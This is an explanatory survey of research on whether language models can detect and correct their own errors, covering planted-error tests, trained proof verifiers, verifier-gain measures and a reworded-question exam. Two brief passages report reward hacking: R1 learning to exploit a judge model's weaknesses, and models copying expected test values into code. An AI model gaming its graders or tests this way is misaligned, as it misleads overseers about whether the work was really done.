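If reinforcement learning strengthens an existing habit, models without reasoning training should sometimes correct themselves too. Silver, Sun and colleagues tested this with seven models in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, and the prompt didn't mention an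 error.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | GSM8K with planted error | MATH | MATH with planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
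| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 were not reasoning models, but they recovered from the planted errors on more than 40% of the school problems and more than half of the competition problems. Some corrections were explicit, such as a remark that the discount in the question was 30%, not 50%. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have. R1's results show how far the amplification can go, since the errors lowered its score by only about seven points on one test and two on the other.

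QwQ's skill was more fragile. Its accuracy on the school problems with planted errors dropped from 66% to 24% when a different model had written the opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting to question itself as it usually did. R1 scored 87% in the same situation.

Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Even so, five of the seven models failed on more than half of the altered school problems. The scores count only final answers, so a model could have recovered by solving the problem afresh without detecting the error. The models also differ in size, maker and training, so the table can't show how much each of these contributed.

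### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because a proof has to be judged on its reasoning. Shao and colleagues also found that models trained this way were bad at judging proofs and often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws. So for DeepSeekMath-V2, they trained a model directly to judge proofs, starting with ones that mathematicians had graded.

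The verifier's basic reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its predicted grade and s is the mathematicians' grade. For example, giving 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians graded 0 earns half the reward. The training software multiplies the basic reward by a score from the second checker, so a correct grade supported by invented flaws can earn nothing. With the second checker, the average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. However, the second checker produced the quality scores, so they are not an independent measure.

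The proof-writing model's reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. It gets 0 for declaring a worthless proof perfect, 0.24 for accurately describing the same proof's faults, and 1 for a correct proof that it recognises as correct. The model therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their remaining faults became harder to find, so the verifier needed new graded examples. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the second checker review any faults it reported. If enough reviews supported the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no run found a real fault, the software labelled the proof correct. Unclear cases went to experts or were thrown out. The last two rounds needed no human grading, and quality checks showed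 that the automated grades agreed well with those of experts. However, if every run misses a fault, the software labels the flawed proof correct, which teaches the verifier to keep missing that fault.

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones until one passed every check or it had completed 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

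Repeated checking is good at catching faults that the model sometimes detects. If each check has only a 5% chance of detecting a fault, 64 checks will all miss it less than 4% of the time. But no number of checks will catch a fault that the model never detects.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* applied similar training to small models in 2026. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Kevin Weil described a less formal version in which GPT-5 acts as its own critic, and said it often finds mistakes when someone feeds its answers back to it. He gave no figures, and the value of such a critic also depends on how often it rejects correct answers, as GPT-4 did with valid graph colourings.

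### Questions without an answer key

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that they apply widely. Each of the training methods needed a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Most questions people ask have no answer key, and a model that learned to check itself on mathematics might not do so when it gives legal advice or summarises a meeting.

The developers acknowledge much of this. DeepSeek's researchers write that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing. When they trained R1 on general requests, they used another model as the judge, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training taught R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an interview reported by The Decoder that classic reinforcement learning works best on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, while training on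 human feedback can handle messier tasks but doesn't scale as well.

Douglas told Patel that a model could help win a Nobel Prize more easily than it could write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because more of the steps in scientific work can be verified. He said that even in programming, models had cheated by copying the values a test expected into their code.

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who found that training models on final answers did not make them good judges of proofs. If the skill did not carry over within mathematics, there is little reason to assume that it will carry over to law or medicine. This concern is not limited to the sceptics. In another interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed why people generalise better than models do.

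Some errors also have causes other than a lack of checking. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* cites research showing that a model's self-correction is limited by what it knows about its own knowledge. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, rereading its answer is unlikely to help.

Optimists answer that developers can build new sources of feedback. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this for proofs, which had no automatic grader until mathematicians graded enough of them to train a verifier. Dubois says that OpenAI has since applied methods developed for checkable problems to messy, real-world work. Where experts largely agree on what counts as a mistake, as in accounting or much of medicine, the approach seems likely to work if someone pays for the grading. It is less promising where experts disagree, though it is also less clear there what a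 correct self-check would be.

### How fast the errors should fall

Brown, Dubois and Douglas all expect further improvement, but none says how quickly errors should decline. Brown predicts only that performance will keep rising. Dubois gives a date for crossing a threshold of usefulness but doesn't give an error rate before or after it.

Douglas came closest to a testable forecast. In May 2025, he predicted that within about seven to twelve months, software agents could do close to a junior engineer's day of work. Dubois's threshold of December 2025 falls at the start of that period, so the forecast seems to have been roughly right. But the amount of work a model can do is only an indirect measure of how often it makes mistakes. Douglas thought a lack of context and difficulty with large, loosely defined tasks had replaced reliability as the main obstacle for such agents.

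LeCun's formula shows why it matters how quickly the error rate falls. With a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. After three years, that length would grow to about 550 steps if the chance of error halved every year, but only to about 105 if it halved every five years.

Giving models more time to think can't replace better training indefinitely. Dubois says the gains flatten out, so doubling the computation spent on an answer may improve accuracy only slightly. His team therefore also tries to get the same accuracy from less thinking. None of the three predicts that errors will disappear, and a lower average error rate would not by itself protect a model from someone searching for a wording that makes it fail.

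## Does checking improve as models improve?

A model that makes fewer mistakes isn't necessarily better at finding the ones it still makes. Its remaining mistakes may be the hardest to spot, and practice at solving problems may not teach it to judge solutions. Researchers therefore measure checking separately from solving.

### What a checker adds

A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the two errors have different consequences. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) combine the rates of both errors in a measure called verifier gain. Suppose a model keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If the model is right with probability a, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with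 probability f, the gain is a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a.

The table applies this formula to three invented checkers, each judging the same 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Accepted answers that are right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 570 of 600 | 360 of 400 | 61% | 61.3% | 1.3 points |
| Balanced | 570 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 89% | 87.7% | 27.7 points |
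| Strict | 300 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 68% | 93.8% | 33.8 points |

The lenient checker rarely rejects a right answer, but it accepts nine in ten wrong ones, so it adds almost nothing. The strict checker gives far fewer correct verdicts than the balanced one but produces a larger gain, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. The strict checker needs about three attempts per accepted answer, compared with about one and a half for the balanced one.

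The formula pools the answers to all questions, which can make a checker look more useful than it is. Suppose the model always gets the same 600 questions right and the other 400 wrong. If it tries again after each rejection, the balanced checker will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of the 400, and the score will stay at 60%. The checker would still help a user who treats the first rejection as "I don't know", because 87.7% of the answers it accepted would be right.

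Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-checker pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. Its predictions matched the actual improvements well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. It therefore seems a good way to compare checkers, even if it overstates how much some of them can improve results.

### Larger models and the generation–verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a similar measure, the generation–verification gap, which is a model's accuracy after filtering its answers by its own judgement minus its accuracy before. The paper also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A model that goes from 40% to 50% has an absolute gap of 10 points and a relative gap of 17%. One that goes from 90% to 95% has an absolute gap of 5 points but a relative gap of 50%.

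The researchers had models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi series generate 128 answers to each question and judge their own answers. These were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further to follow instructions or reason. When the models wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer, the relative gap on mathematics problems rose steadily with the computation used to train them. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Larger models filtered out a larger fraction of their mistakes, but they also had fewer mistakes to filter out. Nearly every method of checking failed to help the smallest models, which had half a billion parameters.

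The gain also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point for models of every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, perhaps because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

Most of the models gained nothing from filtering on Sudoku either, even though the puzzles should be much easier to check than to solve. Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering didn't help. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. The easy check evidently helped only the models that could carry it out.

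### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including reasoning models, on nine tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. On average, they gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other families.

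Better solvers gave more correct verdicts overall, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained no more from self-checking than weaker solvers did. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern. It greatly improved the Qwen3 models' own answers and improved their judgments of other families' answers, but they gained less from judging their own.

Shared errors are one likely reason. Suppose a checker solves the question again and accepts the original answer if the two match. An unrelated checker might get 20% of the questions wrong, with its mistakes spread evenly over four wrong answers, so it would repeat the solver's particular mistake only 5% of the time. If the solver checks itself and misreads the question the same way each time, it might repeat the mistake 80% of the time, even if it is as good at solving problems in general as the unrelated checker.

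To test this, Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. A model's family is only a rough guide to this similarity. For example, the DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained on its own model's outputs.

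Another, less worrying explanation is that a model that checks its work while solving a problem may already have corrected every mistake it could detect. Suppose it would get 40 of 100 questions wrong without checking, and can detect half of those mistakes. If it fixes those 20 before it answers, it will find nothing more in a second review. The measured gain from that review is zero, even though checking has halved the model's errors. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. This difference could also explain why their results differ from those of Song, Zhang and colleagues, who tested only older base models.

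But a phrase that sounds like checking is weak evidence that a model is checking its work, as Kambhampati's group has argued about "wait". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses in which most passages that looked like checking had little effect on the final answer. Even if the less worrying explanation is right, asking a reasoning model whether it is sure of a finished answer will add little.

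### Results from larger closed models

Lu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest closed models. Two studies of closed models suggest that self-checking has remained difficult, but neither covers the best models of December 2026.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught errors least often in its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 judged almost every step correct. All three found errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in those of the two stronger models, so better solvers make mistakes that are harder to detect.

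In Jain's test, GPT-5.4-mini attempted each competition problem eight times and then picked one of its answers. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, and the model picked a right answer on 41.9%. Jain calculates that it captured 36% of the possible improvement, which implies a score of about 35% without selection, so the model's judgement added about seven points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash captured 43% of the possible improvement. Both models judged their own answers better than chance, but far from perfectly.

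### Errors that someone else plants

Models have improved much more clearly at noticing errors that researchers plant. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish the solutions. In one, they had changed 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, which contained 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33.

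A separate test changed a unit partway through the solution, for example giving a time as 14,400 seconds instead of the original 240 minutes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some models lost.

| Accuracy lost (points) | Arithmetic error | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 20 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 1 |
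| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 (gained 1) | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 (gained 1) | 3 |

Larger models handled arithmetic errors far better than smaller ones, but they are also newer and were trained differently, so size may not be the only cause. Aravindan and Kejriwal also had to guess the sizes of the closed models to draw their trend lines.

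According to the paper's abstract, even the largest models lost 20–30% of their accuracy when units were changed. Its detailed results contradict this, since the largest models lost between one and eight points. The test was also partly unfair. The converted values were correct, and many questions didn't specify which unit to use, so a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong. The results therefore do little to support the paper's conclusion that models of every size have trouble with units.

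A model that finishes a user's solution isn't quite checking its own reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) came closer to testing this by altering nine open reasoning models' own chains of thought. They inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of reasoning about another topic. They also made two harmless changes, adding a correct step from another model and paraphrasing the reasoning.

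Each model continued from each altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust if at least five attempts gave the right answer. Most models passed this test on nearly every problem. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with time to reason after each one.

In the same study, models also continued each other's altered chains. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, but the smallest model succeeded on only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B. Recovery therefore depended mainly on the ability of the model continuing the chain.

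Surprisingly, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting a false statement. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% in the models' normal reasoning to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase came early, several models' reasoning was about 60% shorter. Adding "Wait" after a change usually raised the success rate by a few points at most, but the gain was 20.5 points when the change was an early switch to an unrelated topic. The word therefore affects what a model does next, though the sceptics are right that it doesn't prove the model is checking anything.

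In a separate test, models had to find the first wrong step in prewritten reasoning. GPT-4 scored between 17% and 62% on five kinds of task, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64% and 92%. A comparison of two Qwen3 models of the same size suggests that reasoning training contributed to this improvement. The version trained to reason at length scored 50.8% on word-sorting problems and the other scored 2.8%, but the two scored almost the same on arithmetic.

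In von Recum and colleagues' main test, as in Silver and colleagues' experiment, every model had already solved all the problems used and could recover from an error by solving the problem again. A strong model is unlikely to calculate that 40 − 7 = 89, so spotting such an error is more like judging an answer from another model family. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models are better at judging other families' answers, but their results on self-checking suggest that models have made much less progress at finding the mistakes they are prone to make.

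### Training to solve and training to check

Developers might close this gap by training models to check their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify* compared this with ordinary training, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model got a reward for solving mathematics problems. Another copy wrote solutions, which a program marked against the answer key, and got a reward only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. Half of the solutions it judged were wrong, so it could not do well by accepting them all.

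The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics tests, and accuracy at judging solutions that another model had written.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving, after training to check | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Tokens per solution, after training to solve | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
| Tokens per solution, after training to check | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
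| Checking, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Checking, after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Checking, after training to check | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Models trained to check solutions solved problems about as accurately as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns when to recheck its reasoning and does less needless rechecking. Judging a solution without the answer key may also require working through the problem, so practice at checking would be partly practice at solving. Alternating the two kinds of training raised solving accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training to solve alone.

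The paper concludes that learning to solve problems doesn't improve self-checking. Its training curves show this for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the table shows a similar pattern for the two smaller models when they judged another model's solutions. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, training to solve problems improved checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to check. Larger models may learn to check from ordinary training, or this result may be an exception. The researchers did not have the computing power to test larger models.

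*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) had already combined the two kinds of training, also on small models. It reports that a general-purpose outside checker added little to a model trained specifically for mathematics, because the model's answers differed too much from those the checker had learned to judge. This complicates Lu and colleagues' advice to choose a checker unlike the solver, since such a checker may be less able to assess the solver's work even though it is less likely to share the solver's mistakes.

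Training a checker has also helped much larger systems, such as DeepSeekMath-V2. MiniMax's *MaxProof* combined a trained verifier with the company's M3 model and exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. MaxProof also searched many candidate proofs, so this result doesn't show how much the verifier contributed.

### Learning from one's own verdicts

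If a model's verdicts are better than chance, developers could train it on the answers it accepts, without an answer key. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles in which the model had to work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies.

The model judged each of its answers several times. Answers it accepted at least 60% of the time became good examples, and those it rejected at least 60% of the time became bad ones. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the good examples. They trained it only on puzzles with two or three people but tested it on puzzles with up to eight.

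On these puzzles, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 4-billion version rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when an answer key supplied the labels. The 12-billion version reached 52.8% when it could also revise its answers after feedback from its own checks, close to the 53.6% it reached with labels from the answer key.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy for its verdicts to be useful. They infer this from two models. One started at 7.8% and barely improved, and the other started at 31.0% and improved a lot. The threshold could be anywhere between those figures, and it probably depends on the task. In Song, Zhang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, a model that solved only 8.8% of puzzles could nearly triple its score by filtering its answers.

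Even a model above the threshold soon stops improving. Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gain almost disappeared within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. On some questions, rare correct answers may have disappeared because the model did not identify them as correct.

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this slowdown with a simple model. They assume that the quality of a model's ordinary answers and of its self-selected answers both improve at rates that depend on the gap between them, with the ordinary answers improving faster. The gap then shrinks exponentially. If each round halves it, a gap of eight units falls to four, then two, then one, and progress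 slows at the same rate. Their experiments fit this curve, but they measure quality by the probability a model assigns to its own answers, so a model could appear to improve just by becoming more confident. The limit on improvement also applies only when the model receives no new information.

### Judgements that a model doesn't state

A model may contain information about whether an answer is right and still not give a useful verdict when asked. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* began with a pre-registered experiment that met none of the success criteria set before the test. The experiment used a base model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and 51 difficult competition problems. According to the companion paper, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, the model had already failed each problem in all 1,024 attempts.

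A follow-up measured the probabilities that models of up to 72 billion parameters gave to correct and corrupted solutions. The corrupted solutions kept the original final answer, so the test could not show whether a model was sensitive to the reasoning that led to it, although the results at first seemed to confirm the failure.

After the researcher corrected this, the models' internal probabilities distinguished correct solutions from corrupted ones on every problem. The Qwen models, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, could also express the difference as a yes or no. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 could not, but Llama learned to do so after five minutes of training on 1,000 examples of yes-or-no verdicts. Small base models therefore fail at self-checking at least sometimes because they can't report a distinction they already make. Here too, though, the models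 hadn't made the errors themselves, and their own convincing mistakes might not produce the same signal.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used such hidden information to compare attempts at software tasks. A model asked for a score normally reports only the most probable one, so a good attempt and a bad one often tie. They instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. With a 20-level scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash then preferred the successful attempt in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. Repeating the evaluation or combining several criteria also added a few points. Gemini was judging other systems' work, so these gains may not carry over to judging its own.

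Models can learn to recognise a correct fact before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores, so the pattern isn't limited to small models.

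This seems to conflict with Song, Zhang and colleagues' finding that checking barely helps with trivia, but Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers. A model filtering its own answers can't choose one it never produced, even if it would easily recognise it.

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts and continued the training. The models began to give the new answers, but when asked to check a statement, they often accepted the old answer as well as the new one.

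## Do failures under ordinary rewording disappear as models improve?

A model that judges its own work badly can still be reliable if it rarely makes mistakes. Humanity's First Exam (Kelly et al., Google, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models' mistakes are becoming rare.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. Some families use only text, such as a task to put a list in order. Others include a picture and ask, for example, how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Each of the 18 models attempted every prompt six times, without web search or a way to run code.

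Six attempts are enough to estimate the chance that four attempts would all be right. There are 15 ways to pick four attempts out of six. If a model gets five of the six right, only five of those 15 picks contain no error, so it scores a third on that prompt. Family pass^4 multiplies the scores for the four prompts, so one error in 24 attempts cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

The table compares each model's family pass^4 with the score it would get if all its attempts were equally likely to fail.

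| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt, all right | Sixteen in a row if errors were spread evenly | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 34% | 73.7% |
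| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Every model did much better than an even spread of errors would predict, because its errors cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Its scores imply that it answered about 11 prompts wrong on all or nearly all six attempts, which accounts for most of the 73. Asking again would not help with those prompts, and if the wrong answer is the same each time, comparing the answers would not reveal the error either.

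Weaker models make more random errors. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Random errors may be the first to disappear as models improve. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each solved about 98% of prompts at least once in four attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.5% all four times, compared with 94.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

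### One bad prompt in four

If a model failed because it lacked a skill, such as counting, it should fail most of the prompts in a counting family. The leading models rarely do. Gemini 4 Carbon was right four times out of four on 93.8% of prompts. If its failures on the prompts in a family were independent, its family pass^4 would be 0.938^4, or 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%. For the top 12 models, this difference was 1.9 to 7.8 points. When one of these models made any error in a family, it usually erred on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly all six times.

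Different models often fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Together, the 18 models got that prompt wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but got the other three wrong in only 11 of 324.

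This is weaker evidence than it first appears for Chollet's view that a trivial edit can break a working answer. The edits change the task more than the new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic or the Alice in Wonderland study do. In one published family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants, each with a new picture, ask for the third letter of each word, all the vowels, or the second consonant of each word. Finding the second consonant takes a little more thought than finding the second letter, for people too. Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seeds, so a variant that most models fail may simply be a harder question. The seed was the worst prompt in about a quarter of the failing families, as chance would predict, so the models did not generally do worse on a prompt just because it was a variant.

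### Pictures and thinking time

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and spot-checked its labels. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading a picture. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were off by one.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% overall, with about 97% on families without pictures and about 89% on families with them. This gap was the smallest of any model's, and Claude Fable 5.1's was the largest, at 46 points.

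Longer reasoning greatly improved results on text tasks but barely helped on visual ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the mathematical tasks rose from 57.2% to 98.3%, although it used only about 200 reasoning tokens per prompt even at its highest setting.

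A likely reason is that a longer chain of thought lets a model catch a slip in a procedure, but a model that has misread a picture reasons from the same misreading each time it rechecks its work. More thought may even lower accuracy on visual tasks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 62.1% on them at low effort and 47.9% at its highest setting, where it wrote about 23 times as much. With only 51 visual families, some of that difference could be chance.

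Models failed to carry out a simple text procedure in 132 of the cases that the judge examined, nearly all of them involving the smallest models. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, an error it could have caught just by comparing its last two lines.

In about 8% of the wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the key condition. ChatGPT's answer about the kilo of feathers was the same kind of error, the kind Chollet's theory predicts most directly. Such errors occurred in fewer than 1% of all attempts here, but the rate depends on the mix of prompts and would presumably be higher on an exam made up of altered riddles.

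### How people did on the same questions

Four people attempted each of 315 candidate seeds with pen and paper but no calculator. They typically took a minute or two per question and were right 80.3% of the time. A reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers to human error rather than faulty questions. These results suggest that people also often get easy questions wrong, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that a person who understands a school problem will solve it every time.

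Kelly and colleagues kept only the seeds that at least three of the four people solved. They then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families, mostly because a prompt was ambiguous, a variant changed the task, or the answer key was wrong. Such faults are evidently common even in questions written to be simple, and without this kind of audit, researchers could easily mistake them for failures of reasoning.

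On the 136 seeds that passed selection, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, and all four people were correct on 63% of the seeds. On the full set of prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single attempts, and all four of its attempts at a prompt were correct 97.5% of the time. The selection should have favoured the people, since it kept questions that most people had solved and some model had failed. But four attempts by one model are likely to agree more than single attempts by four different people, and nobody measured how consistently one person would answer across a whole family.

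The relative difficulty of the seed types also differed between people and models. People did worst on the mathematical seeds (76%) and best on the visual ones (84%), while the models averaged 98% on the mathematical seeds and 83% on the visual ones. A few of the human mistakes resembled ones that language models commonly make. When a question asked about a historical event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

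### How much the selection matters

Kelly and colleagues chose both the seeds and the variants because at least one earlier model had failed them, so the exam's scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. This selection also makes it harder to compare models over time, because it targeted the weak points of the models in use in mid-2026. A later model with different weak points would look better even if it made as many errors overall. The fairest comparison is between successive versions of a model, neither of which was used in the selection.

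| Model line | Failed attempts, earlier version | Failed attempts, later version | Family pass^4, earlier version | Family pass^4, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol (5.6, then 6.2) | 12.8% | 2.7% | 54.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT Terra (5.6, then 6.1) | 18.4% | 5.3% | 39.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT Luna (5.6, then 6) | 24.1% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet (5, then 5.5) | 33.4% | 8.3% | 32.9% | 67.6% |
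| Claude Opus (5, then 5.5) | 18.7% | 8.8% | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable (5.1, then 5.2) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini Flash (3.6, then 3.8) | 16.2% | 12.9% | 44.7% | 56.8% |

Failures fell by more than half in five of the seven lines. GPT Luna, one of the smallest models in the exam, did not improve.

The earlier versions may still have been at a disadvantage because they are more closely related to the models used in the selection. That disadvantage was probably not large, since GPT-5.5, which was used in the selection, scored 51.7% on family pass^4, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't, scored only slightly higher.

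Kelly and colleagues had to drop only six of 321 seed questions for lack of four variants that each made at least one model fail. This favours the sceptics, because it means that almost every easy question a model had once got wrong had several close variants that a model also got wrong. However, the threshold was low, since a variant needed only one failure in 28 attempts (four by each of seven models).

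### Rewording text questions

Other tests from 2026 used text alone and made changes closer to ordinary rewording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven increasingly strong kinds of change to the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Distracting material made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models handled most changes of phrasing and format.

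Harder problems leave more room for failure. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the AIME 2026 competition problems lowered a 375-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90.0% to 86.7% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems, so the larger model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer.

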